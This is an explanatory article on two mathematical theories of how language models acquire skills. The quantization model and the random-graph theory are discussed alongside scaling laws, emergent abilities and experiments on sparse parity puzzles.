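# Random-graph and quantization theories of how language models acquire combinations of skills

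## What are these theories trying to explain?

The quantization model and the random-graph theory of skills are mathematical attempts to explain why a language model's average error falls smoothly as the model grows, while particular abilities seem to appear at particular sizes. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (March 2023), Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark proposed that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge, starting with those most often needed for prediction. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (July 2023), Arora and Goyal proposed that each piece of text requires a small random set of skills, so a model that makes fewer mistakes on texts must have become competent at most skills and most combinations of them.

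### Next-token prediction and its errors

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training runs real text through the network and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* uses the example "Fuel costs an arm and a", where a good model puts most of its probability on "leg".

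The standard score for such predictions is the cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probability q to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log q. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and it is 0.69 for a probability of 1/2, 4.6 for 1/100, and 0 for 1. The model's overall loss is the average per token over a large body of text that it did not see in training, and lower is better.

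No model can bring the loss to zero, because writers have choices. Suppose half of all writers would continue some sentence with "tea" and the other half with "coffee". Even a perfect model, which gives each word one half, pays 0.69 nats here, and that unavoidable cost is the entropy of the next word. A model that gives "tea" 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1 pays 1.20 on average. The difference of 0.51 is its excess loss (textbooks call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and better training can remove it. In general:

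expected loss = entropy of the text + excess loss

Nobody knows the entropy of English exactly. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated it by having people guess the next letter of a text. Language models also predict the next piece of a text, and their loss gives an upper bound on the entropy. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) puts the figure at 2.56 nats per token, which agrees with Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character. But in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), Scheibner, Smith and Bialek ran four models of one to eight billion parameters on web text and found that the loss per character, and so the bound, kept falling slowly as they supplied more preceding text, up to about ten thousand characters, with no sign of levelling off. Arora and Goyal point out that one cannot tell from the corpus alone how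 much of a model's loss on a given word is entropy and how much is excess. In practice, researchers infer the split from a fitted curve.

### Scaling laws

That curve is a power law, which means that multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor, as in y = c·x^(−α). On a plot with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues demonstrated in 2020 that the loss of language models falls in this way over many orders of magnitude.

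The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final loss with

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 stands for the entropy of the text. The middle term is the cost of having a network of finite size, and the last is the cost of training it on a finite amount of text for a finite number of steps. Together those two terms make up the excess loss.

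The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives a parameter term of about 0.08, a data term of about 0.16 and a total of 1.94. Tenfold more data divides the data term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9, and lowers the total to 1.86, a drop of four per cent. Tenfold more parameters as well lowers it to 1.81. Together, these changes roughly halve the excess over the constant term, from 0.25 to 0.12, but the constant is so large that the total falls only slightly. Arora and Goyal build on this point because they attribute mistakes of understanding to the excess.

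The original constants have since been revised. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure, refitted the formula and got a floor of 1.82 and a data exponent of 0.366. They traced the discrepancy to an optimizer that had stopped too early and to rounding in the printed exponents. With their constants, tenfold more data divides the data term by 2.3, and Chinchilla's excess is about 0.16 rather than 0.25, so the size of the excess depends a good deal on the fit. The additive form is still in use, and *Skaling* (2026) counts it among the two most widely used. It describes models within the fitted range well, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its forecasts got worse the further they went beyond that range.

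### Abilities that appeared at particular sizes

Loss is an average over everything in a corpus, and performance on single tasks did not follow it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares the two. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion version 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects where guessing scores 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion model scored 60%.

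Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered dozens of such cases and gave them a name. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have foretold it. A few of their entries:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10^19 |
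| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10^22 |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10^23 |
| MMLU exam, 26 topics | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10^23 |
| MMLU exam, 30 topics | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

When GPT-3 did no better than chance on the test in the last row, its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same basic design and more scale. In the two MMLU rows, Chinchilla matched Gopher's ability with a quarter of the parameters and about the same computation, so an ability has no fixed model size at which it must appear.

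These gains may not have been as sudden as they look. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the rise from 8% to 80% spans a thirteenfold increase in size with no measurements in between. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence", since most tasks improve gradually and a logarithmic axis makes the improvement look quick. Wei and colleagues themselves warned that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual gains look like jumps. "Emergence" here therefore means only that an ability appears at some scale, whether quickly or slowly.

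Some transitions are abrupt within a single training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained small models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size that differed in their random starting values. On a task that required the model to repeat an earlier sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed near zero and then rose sharply, at a different moment in each run. In some of the smaller models it never rose. At the two largest sizes all ten runs succeeded, and larger models learned the task earlier on average. The size at which a model acquires an ability therefore depends partly on chance, and larger models are more likely to acquire it.

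Ganguli and colleagues compared the situation to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than any one day. A single task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so it can change fast without noticeably affecting the average. This surely explains how smooth averages and abrupt tasks can coexist, but not why the average should follow a power law or why one ability should come before another.

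### Zipf's law and random graphs

The quantization model borrows its central assumption from Zipf's law, a rule of thumb that the r-th most common word occurs about 1/r times as often as the most common one. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of slightly over a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, so the law would give 34,986 for "of" and 23,324 for "and". The actual counts are 36,411 and 28,852, which is a rough fit. The general version makes frequency proportional to 1/r^s, with an exponent s that varies from case to case.

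Such a list has a long tail. If s is exactly 1, the words ranked 101 to 1,000 together make up about as much of the text as those ranked 11 to 100, though each is much rarer. If the list is infinite, s must be greater than 1, or the frequencies would add up to more than the whole. Michaud and colleagues apply the same kind of law to pieces of knowledge instead of words, and write the exponent as α + 1, with α positive.

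Arora and Goyal borrow the random graph from mathematics. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with lines between some of them. In a random graph, chance decides where the lines go. For example, you can toss a biased coin for every pair of nodes and draw a line whenever it lands heads. Random graphs can change abruptly. Once the chance of heads passes a certain threshold, no nodes are left without a line. Quanta Magazine presents this behaviour as the reason random graphs looked promising as a model of emergence.

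The random-graph theory uses a graph with two rows of dots. Each dot in the upper row is a piece of text, between a paragraph and a few pages long. Each dot in the lower row is a skill, such as grasping what "because" implies, dividing one number by another or spotting irony. Lines run only between the rows. Each text has lines to k skills chosen at random, and a line means that a reader needs that skill to understand the text. With a million texts, ten thousand skills and k = 5, a skill has 500 lines on average.

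Arora and Goyal use examples to justify treating the skills a text requires as chosen at random. For instance, texts in which the reader must work out whom a pronoun refers to describe all sorts of scenes, from council meetings to football matches, and the other skills needed to understand them vary just as haphazardly.

### Why combinations are a puzzle of their own

Suppose there are ten thousand skills and a million texts, each using five of them. Most pairs of skills never appear together, because each text contains ten pairs, giving at most ten million across all the texts, while ten thousand skills form about fifty million pairs. The gap is far wider for groups of four, since ten thousand skills yield (10^4)^4 = 10^16 ordered groups. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2024) estimates the stock of usable public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, or 3 × 10^14,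 with a 90% interval from a third of that to a little over three times as much. Even if every token introduced a new group of four, the stock would cover only about 3% of them.

This count somewhat favors the argument because it treats the same four skills in a different order as a different foursome, and for most purposes the order hardly matters. Dividing by the 24 possible orders leaves about 4 × 10^14 foursomes, roughly one per token, and a rich text may contain dozens of foursomes. The number of skills is also unknown. Quanta Magazine uses 1,000 skills and a trillion foursomes, but ignoring order reduces that trillion to about 40 billion, which leaves some 7,000 tokens of existing text for each.

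The argument holds for larger sets of skills. Arora and Goyal take eight skills at a time from ten thousand, which gives about 2.5 × 10^27 sets, ignoring order. No corpus could contain more than a tiny fraction of them, so a model that can handle even a tenth must be handling combinations that were not in its training data. Noam Chomsky made a similar argument, which he called the poverty of the stimulus, that children hear too little speech to have learned every construction by example. The counting argument also bears on the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots" that only stitch together pieces of their training data. But counting shows only that memorization could not explain an ability to handle unseen combinations. Direct tests are needed to establish whether models have that ability.

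Michaud and colleagues aim to derive the scaling law from pieces of knowledge that a network either has or lacks. Arora and Goyal assume the scaling law, needing only its general form and not its constants, and ask how much a given fall in excess loss must improve competence on single skills and on combinations of them.

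## How can loss fall smoothly if skills are learned one at a time?

In the quantization model, the loss falls smoothly because it averages over a very large number of separate skills, each relevant to a small share of tokens. Michaud and colleagues call each skill a quantum, after Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in indivisible packets. A quantum might be a fact, a habit such as continuing a numbered list with the next number, or a procedure such as addition. A network needs the addition procedure to continue "2534 + 7261 =", because it can hardly have memorized every sum of that size.

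### The three hypotheses

Michaud and colleagues put forward three informal conjectures:

1. Prediction draws on a list of discrete quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which ones it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Scaling up takes it further down the same list.
3. The use frequency of a quantum, meaning the share of tokens whose prediction benefits from it, falls as a power of its rank in the list.

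If all three hold, a single number describes how far a network has got. That number is n, the count of quanta it has learned, and these are always the n at the top of the list. The use frequency of the quantum with rank j is

p_j = j^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1), a value of the Riemann zeta function, is the sum of 1/j^(α+1) over all ranks and makes the frequencies add up to one. With α = 0.5 it equals 2.61, so the top quantum serves 38% of tokens, the tenth 1.2% and the hundredth 0.04%.

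### From use frequencies to a loss curve

Deriving a loss curve from these frequencies requires two more assumptions. The first is that each token depends on a single quantum. Such tokens are called monogenic, after the genetics term for traits that one gene controls. The second is that learning a quantum lowers the loss by the same amount, g, on every token that uses it.

Now take a network with n quanta. A token whose quantum the network has learned costs L∞ on average, and any other token costs L∞ + g. The average loss is therefore

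L_n = L∞ + g × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose quantum the network still lacks. L∞ plays the part of the entropy, and everything after it is excess loss. For large n, the sum is close to the area under the curve x^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity, divided by ζ(α+1). That area is n^(−α)/α, so

L_n − L∞ ≈ g / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^(−α)

The exponent drops from α + 1 to α because there are so many rare quanta. The n quanta between rank n and rank 2n each have a frequency of order n^(−(α+1)), so their combined frequency is of order n^(−α).

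With α = 0.5, a network that has learned 100 quanta lacks the right one for 7.6% of tokens. At 10,000 quanta the share is 0.77%, so a hundredfold increase in quanta cuts the excess loss tenfold. Real language models seem to have a much heavier tail. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. With that value for α, a network with 10,000 quanta would still lack the right one for 44% of tokens, and halving its excess loss would take 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many quanta. With the exponent of 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for parameters, it would take only about eight times as many, so the result depends heavily on which fitted exponent is used for α.

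The same formula explains why loss falls smoothly. When a network with n quanta learns one more, its excess loss falls by a fraction of about α/n. With α = 0.5, that is 0.5% at n = 100 and 0.005% at n = 10,000, far too little to notice on a loss curve. But loss on the few tokens that use the new quantum falls by the full gain g at once.

### How much the assumptions matter

The derivation works without the one-quantum assumption, but it does require that the gains from different quanta add. Suppose a token draws on five quanta, and each lowers its loss by g whether or not the network has the other four. The token then counts towards five use frequencies instead of one, and the sum over missing quanta still gives the average excess loss. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens polygenic and suspect that most tokens in real text are polygenic.

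An appendix to the paper shows that the argument also doesn't require every quantum to bring the same gain. Suppose that before learning a quantum the network gives the right token a probability of p_j, its overall frequency, and afterwards predicts it with certainty. The gain is then −log p_j, which is larger for rarer quanta, and the excess loss has an extra term proportional to n^(−α) log n. With α = 0.5, going from 100 to 10,000 quanta now cuts the excess by a factor of 6.1 instead of ten. A power law fitted between those two points would have an exponent of 0.39, though the logarithm matters less as n grows. The appendix also covers a milder case, in which learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the right token by a fixed factor. Every quantum then brings the same gain, the logarithm of that factor, and the loss follows a pure power law on top of a constant.

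If the gain shrank with rank as j^(−γ), the excess loss would still follow a power law, but a steeper one, n^(−(α+γ)). A measured loss exponent alone is therefore not enough to tell how fast the use frequencies fall.

### Parameters, data and training steps

Nobody can count quanta directly, so the theory has to specify how many a model will learn with a given number of parameters or a given amount of data or training.

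To explain how loss falls with network size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for N/C quanta, and its excess loss falls as N^(−α) if data and training time are plentiful. In this account, extra parameters only add room for more quanta. They concede that this is too simple, since larger networks also learn more efficiently from the same data.

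For data, they assume that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains at least τ tokens that use it. A set of D tokens contains about D·p_j examples of the quantum with rank j, so the last quantum learned, with rank n, satisfies D·p_n = τ. The number of quanta learned is therefore proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). If τ is 1,000 and α is 0.5, the hundredth quantum takes 2.6 million tokens and the ten-thousandth takes 2.6 billion, a thousandfold increase in data for a hundredfold increase in quanta. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, specify that D must count unique tokens, because repeating the same corpus adds no new examples of a rare skill.

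When a network sees each token only once, the number of training steps may be the limit instead. A quantum that few tokens use contributes little to the average adjustment at each step, so Michaud and colleagues suppose that the time to learn it is proportional to 1/p_j. The quantum with rank n then takes n^(α+1) times as long to learn as the first, and the excess loss falls with the number of steps S as S^(−α/(α+1)). This assumes that the network learns all quanta in parallel. If it learned them one after another, the total time to learn the first n would grow as n^(α+2), and the excess loss would fall as S^(−α/(α+2)).

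| Resource | Assumption | Quanta learned | Exponent of excess loss | Increase that halves it, α = 0.5 | Same, α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters N | C parameters per quantum | N/C | α | 4 times | 4,200 times |
| Unique tokens D | τ examples per quantum | proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)) | α/(α+1) | 8 times | 8,500 times |
| Training steps S | learning time proportional to 1/p_j | proportional to S^(1/(α+1)) | α/(α+1) | 8 times | 8,500 times |

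Assuming that every quantum needs the same number of examples and the same capacity is a simplification. The formal restatement in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives each task its own example threshold and capacity requirement. If these vary without a trend along the list, they average out and the exponents stay the same. But if the capacity needed for the jth quantum grew as j^c, n quanta would need about n^(1+c) parameters, and the parameter exponent would drop from α to α/(1+c).

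What happens when parameters and data are both scarce? In the original model the tighter limit simply decides n. Xu and colleagues replace this hard limit with a gradual one:

1/n = A/N + B/D^(1/(α+1))

where A and B are constants, and they take the excess loss to be proportional to n^(−α). This differs in a testable way from Hoffmann and colleagues' additive formula, in which extra data lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. If both resources limit a single n, a small model has no room for what the extra data could teach it. Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, passing over them repeatedly. The benefit of more data did grow with model size. The additive formula had a root-mean-square error of 0.027 in the loss and the quanta formula 0.013, with one constant fewer. An extra constant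 for how sharply one limit gives way to the other reduced it to 0.008.

This is decent evidence that parameters and data limit some common quantity, at least in small models trained on the same data more than once. It is weaker evidence that this quantity is a number of discrete skills. The hypotheses also determine only the two ends of the formula, where either parameters or data are unlimited, and not how Xu and colleagues joined them.

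### Deriving the learning times

The assumption that learning time is proportional to 1/p_j is the least rigorous part of the argument. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) objected that the 2023 derivation was schematic and had no link to how networks actually train. They derived the rule from the training of a simplified learner whose strength at each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers. Training raises each number at a rate proportional to the other, so the strength hardly moves at first, then rises quickly and levels off at its target. With unlimited data, the skill's use frequency enters the solution only as a multiplier of time. A skill that comes up half as often therefore follows the same S-shaped curve at half the speed and takes twice as long to learn, as the 1/p_j rule predicts.

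Nam and colleagues arrive at the same three exponents and give conditions for each. For instance, the law for training steps holds only while N^(α+1) is much larger than the number of steps, because otherwise the learner's capacity limits the loss before its training time does. They also find that the best way to use a fixed amount of computation, measured as parameters times steps, is to train just long enough to master the last skill the learner has room for. Steps then grow as N^(α+1) and computation as N^(α+2), so the excess loss falls with computation to the power −α/(α+2). With α = 0.5, halving the excess loss takes four times the parameters, eight times the steps and 32 times the computation.

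Their learner starts out with the skills ready-made, each tied to its own inputs, and only has to turn them up to full strength. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, analyzed a two-layer network that has to find the components for itself. Its task is to imitate a sum of many simple units, whose weights can fall off as a power law. They proved that the network picks up each unit in an abrupt transition, and that with many units at different times the total error follows a smooth scaling law. The inputs are random numbers, a long way from text, but the proof does establish that ordinary training can produce a smooth average out of abrupt parts. (Experiments on artificial parity puzzles, which the next section takes up, test the same idea on networks too complicated to solve exactly.)

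### Hutter's memorizing learner

The data law has a close forerunner in *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021). Hutter wanted the simplest possible learner whose error falls as a slow power of the amount of data. Statistical models with a fixed number of parameters typically improve as D^(−1/2) or D^(−1), but large networks improved more slowly, with measured exponents below one half. Hutter conjectured that no finite list of things to learn could explain this, so he gave his learner an infinite one.

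The learner only memorizes. Each example is an item with a label, say a word and its class, and after seeing an item once the learner always labels it correctly. Its only errors are on items it has never seen. Item j comes up next with probability p_j, and it was absent from all D earlier examples with probability (1 − p_j)^D, so

expected error = sum over all items of p_j (1 − p_j)^D

Items with p_j well above 1/D have almost certainly appeared, and items with p_j well below it probably have not, so the learner knows the list roughly down to the rank n where p_n = 1/D. This is the data law with τ = 1, and frequencies proportional to j^(−(α+1)) give the same exponent, α/(α+1).

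Hutter also tried other distributions. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D, much faster than in most experiments on real networks. If there are finitely many items, all equally common, the error falls exponentially. He also calculated the error curve for the first 20,469 words of a book from the Calgary Corpus, a standard set of test files. It followed a power law reasonably well at first and then fell faster, because a finite text has a finite vocabulary.

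These curves are averages, and a single run can look very different. Part of the noise comes from scoring one prediction at a time as right or wrong, and averaging over time or over a large test set removes most of it. The rest comes from luck in the training data, which matters a good deal if one example is enough to learn a quantum. In that case, a quantum with an expected 1.3 examples appears in 73% of training sets, and one with an expected 0.7 appears in 50%, so models trained on two sets of the same size learn noticeably different quanta. If the threshold is 100 examples, a quantum with an expected 130 examples passes it more than 99% of the time, and one with an expected 70 almost never does. So for a given number of learned quanta, a larger τ makes it easier to predict which ones are learned, and the loss curve varies less between training sets.

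*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) classifies both theories as accounts of memorization. Hutter's theory does describe memorization. Michaud and colleagues intend a quantum to apply to cases absent from the training data, as addition applies to new sums, but their equations represent each quantum only by how often it comes up, so they would be the same if every quantum were a memorized fact.

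Hutter considered this kind of extension and wrote that his analysis would nearly carry over if all possible inputs could be divided in advance into cells whose members should be treated the same way. Quanta are in effect such cells. But he thought it more plausible that the way a learner groups inputs would depend on how much data it had seen, and that this would affect the scaling. The quantization model excludes this possibility by fixing the list of quanta in advance. It also covers model size and computation, which Hutter's theory does not address.

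### Prerequisites and combinations

The original model treats the quanta as independent, so a network learns them strictly in order of how often they are used. Michaud and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that quanta may instead form a hierarchy of dependencies. For example, a network must be able to add before it can multiply long numbers by the school method, no matter how often multiplication appears in its training text. A rare prerequisite could therefore delay a common skill, and the network would no longer learn skills in order of frequency. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also criticizes the hypothesis for leaving the dependencies and composition of skills largely unexplored. In some of the later accounts reviewed in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), prerequisites or composition determine the order instead. The paper also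 cites evidence from language models saved at intervals during training, which learned component tasks before the composite ones.

Assuming additive gains is just as restrictive, because it implies that a network with half of the quanta relevant to a task gets half of the benefit. The task then improves gradually if its quanta lie far apart in the list, and quickly if they lie close together. But if only the final answer to a five-step calculation counts, a network gets no benefit until it has learned all five steps. No task in the original model needs several quanta at once, so its loss formula gives no prediction for composite skills.

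## Do neural networks learn this way when the data are built from separate skills?

Nobody has a full list of the skills behind ordinary text, so the quantization model is hard to test directly on language models. Researchers have instead built artificial data sets from separate puzzles whose number, frequency and difficulty they choose. On such data, small networks learn the puzzles one by one while their average loss falls smoothly. But the timing differs somewhat from the prediction, and frequency no longer determines the order of learning when one puzzle builds on another.

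### Sparse parity

The parity of a string of zeros and ones is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. In a sparse parity puzzle, the answer is the parity of only a few positions, and the network has to learn from examples which positions those are. Suppose they are the second, third and seventh. In the string 1011001 these positions hold 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is 0. Flipping the third bit changes the answer to 1, while flipping the fourth leaves it at 0.

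The parity puzzle is a good stand-in for a quantum because partly solving it doesn't improve predictions. A network that has found two of the three positions still can't do better than guess, because the unknown bit reverses the answer half of the time. Guessing between two equally likely answers gives a loss of one bit, or 0.69 nats. If the string has 100 positions, there are 161,700 possible triples, and looking at single positions or pairs doesn't help identify the right one.

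Michaud and colleagues combined 500 of these puzzles into one data set, which they called multitask sparse parity. Each input has 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits. Exactly one of them is set to 1, and its position determines which puzzle the network must solve. The other 100 are random task bits, and each puzzle uses its own set of three. The same task bits can therefore give the answer 0 for one puzzle and 1 for another.

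A puzzle's frequency falls as j^(−1.4), where j is its rank, so α is 0.4. The most common puzzle makes up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about 0.006%. At each training step, the network processes a batch of 20,000 examples, which includes roughly 6,900 examples of the most common puzzle and about one example of the rarest.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer, which is a row of units (neurons) between input and output. They used 10 to 500 neurons and trained for 200,000 steps, with fresh examples at each step. To study the effect of the amount of data, they instead made repeated passes over fixed training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

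The average loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, training steps and examples. The loss on each puzzle, however, stayed flat and then dropped, usually earlier for more common puzzles. Similarly, each puzzle had a rough network width below which networks failed to learn it and above which they succeeded. The results for width were noisier than those for data, possibly because the random starting values influence which puzzles a network learns.

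*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* measures the smoothing in a similar experiment with 64 two-bit parity puzzles. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop in the loss on a typical puzzle. The rank correlation between a puzzle's frequency and its learning time was −0.80, so more frequent puzzles were generally, but not always, learned sooner.

These data satisfy two of the three quantization hypotheses by design, since they consist of separate skills whose frequencies follow a power law. The experiments therefore test only the remaining one, that networks learn the most-used skills first. They show that the proposed mechanism can work, but not that text has the same structure.

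### Where the numbers miss

If learning time were proportional to 1/p_j, the rarest of the 500 puzzles would take about 6,000 times as long to learn as the most common one. Michaud and colleagues, who counted a puzzle as learned once its loss fell below 0.1 bits, found that learning time grew only as p_j^(−0.81), which reduces the factor to about 1,150. The average loss also fell faster with training steps than the theory predicts, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29.

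The shorter learning times explain less than half of this gap. Putting the measured 0.81 into the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to 0.35. The finite list of puzzles is another likely cause. The theory assumes an infinite list, whose long tail keeps the loss up, but here the loss reaches zero once the network has learned all 500 puzzles. Going from 10 to 100 learned puzzles divides the remaining loss by 4.1, compared with 2.5 on an infinite list. This would produce an apparent exponent of 0.44 even if learning times followed 1/p_j exactly. The learning times are therefore better evidence against the 1/p_j rule than the slope of the loss curve is.

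The parameter exponent only roughly matched the predicted value, α. It was too low for small α and too high for large α. A finite list can only make the curve steeper, so something else must explain the low exponents at small α. Michaud and colleagues suspect that a network's size affects how well training works as well as how much the network can hold.

With more data, too, the loss fell faster than predicted when α was small, but the number of puzzles learned grew roughly as D^(1/(α+1)), as the theory predicts. Michaud and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their stopping rule. They recorded each network when its average loss on new examples was lowest, before it had learned all the puzzles it would eventually learn. A finite list of puzzles would have much the same effect, because it changes the loss without changing the number learned.

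Later fits came closer to the predicted exponents for parameters. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* reports parameter exponents within 6% of the prediction for three values of α, using networks of ten widths. The data exponents were off by 10 to 27%, even though the fit covered only the middle part of each curve. They also depended on where that part began and ended.

### A learner with an exact solution

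Michaud and colleagues assumed the learning times, the number of examples a skill needs and the number of parameters it takes up. Nam and colleagues derived the first of these and measured the other two. Since exactly one control bit is on at a time, an example of one skill never affects their simplified learner's strength at another, so they could solve for each skill separately. With unlimited data, the strength at a skill after training time t, as a share of full strength, is

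r_j(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r_0 − 1) × e^(−c p_j t))

where r_0 is the share at the start and c is a constant that depends mainly on the learning rate (the size of the training steps). The 1/p_j rule follows because time enters only through the product p_j·t.

The formula also explains the plateau. If a skill starts at 0.01% of full strength, it reaches 10% after 7.0 units of time and 90% after 11.4, where one unit is 1/(c p_j). Progress is therefore barely visible for the first three fifths of that time. A lower starting strength lengthens the plateau but doesn't change how long the skill takes to go from 10% to 90%.

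Unlike this learner, real networks have to discover the parity functions, so Nam and colleagues added one constant for each kind of resource. They set the constants by training networks on a single skill, then used them to predict results for five skills. The main tests used networks of 1,000 neurons, 32 task bits and α = 0.6.

| Resource | Constant measured on one skill | Assumption of the quantization model that it replaces |
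|---|---|---|
| Training time | learning 22 times slower than with built-in skills | learning time proportional to 1/p_j |
| Data | 800 examples per skill | τ examples per quantum |
| Size | 4 hidden neurons per skill | C parameters per quantum |

With these constants, the theory predicted fairly well when each of the five skills would appear. This is a stronger result than fitting a power law to the average, because it predicts individual skills that the researchers had not used for fitting. They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on five skills with α = 0.9. The time at which each skill began to appear grew as its rank to the power 1.9, as the 1/p_j rule implies.

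The details of the curves matched the predictions less well. Networks took longer than predicted to reach full strength, because each skill uses several neurons that finish learning at different times. With limited data, the learner was predicted to reach half strength with 600 of the 800 examples, but real networks switched more abruptly. Narrow networks also varied a lot from run to run, and some used neurons for a rare skill before a more common one.

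Learning times followed 1/p_j here but not in the earlier experiment, possibly because the training methods differed. Nam and colleagues trained most of their networks with plain gradient descent, while Michaud and colleagues used a method called Adam.

### Skills that take turns

Training computes a gradient for each parameter, which measures how quickly the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a rare skill causes only small movements. Adam divides each movement by the recent typical size of that parameter's gradient, so even a weak gradient can produce a sizeable step, provided no stronger one acts on the same parameter.

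In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network with Adam on two independent parity puzzles, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. The network took only about twice as long to learn the rarer puzzle, and it began improving rapidly on that puzzle just as it finished learning the common one. They called this the Domino effect.

They proposed the Geometry model to explain it. The model treats the network's parameters as the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space, and each skill as a direction in it. The further the point has moved in a skill's direction, the better the network is at that skill. The loss is the sum of the network's shortfalls on all skills, each weighted by the skill's frequency. In the simplest case, the directions are at right angles, so progress on one skill doesn't affect the others.

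Liu and colleagues trained this model on two skills with three methods. With plain gradient descent, the time needed to learn the rarer skill grew roughly as 1/p. With SignGD, an extreme form of Adam that moves every parameter by the same fixed amount, that time levelled off at about twice the time for the common skill, no matter how rare the other skill was. Adam with its usual settings fell in between.

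SignGD uses only the sign of each gradient. If the common skill pulls a parameter one way with strength 0.9 and the rare skill pulls it the other way with strength 0.1, the sum has the common skill's sign. The common skill therefore sets the direction of nearly all parameter updates at first. Once the network has learned that skill, its pull vanishes, and the rare skill sets the direction of steps as large as before. Liu and colleagues describe this as competition for a shared resource, and built a simpler "Resource model" in which each skill's rate of progress depends on its share of the total pull.

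The Domino model is the limiting case in which every skill is far rarer than the one before. The network learns skills strictly one after another, and each takes the same time t_0, so n skills take n·t_0. Excess loss falls as a power law in training steps, with exponent α rather than the original theory's α/(α+1). For α = 0.4, the exponent is 0.40 instead of 0.29, which brings it closer to the measured 0.45.

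Liu and colleagues then went back to the data set with 500 puzzles and trained networks with four settings of Adam. The exponents varied with the setting, and none matched either theory exactly. For the settings that trained best, the exponents tended to lie between the two predictions. A measured step exponent therefore reflects the training method as well as the frequencies of the skills, so it is risky to infer the frequencies from the exponent, or the reverse.

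When the Geometry model has more skills than dimensions, the skills' directions can no longer all be at right angles, and learning a common skill can make the network worse at a rare one than if it guessed. With 1,000 skills and frequencies proportional to 1/j, the loss fell with the number of dimensions with an exponent of 0.34, the same as Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for parameters. Liu and colleagues contrast this with the quantization model, which gives an exponent of zero for such frequencies, but that result again assumes infinitely many skills. If there are only 1,000, going from 10 to 100 learned skills halves the quantization model's remaining loss, for an apparent exponent of 0.30. The match with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent is therefore weak evidence that overlapping directions explain the scaling of language models.

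### Skills made of other skills

In all of these models, a skill's progress depends on other skills only through competition, but a composite skill also depends on its parts. Liu and colleagues gave a network strings of 32 bits and three equally frequent tasks: finding the parity of bits 1 and 2, of bits 3 and 4, and of all four bits. The third answer is the parity of the first two. The network began to improve at the third task just after it had mastered the other two.

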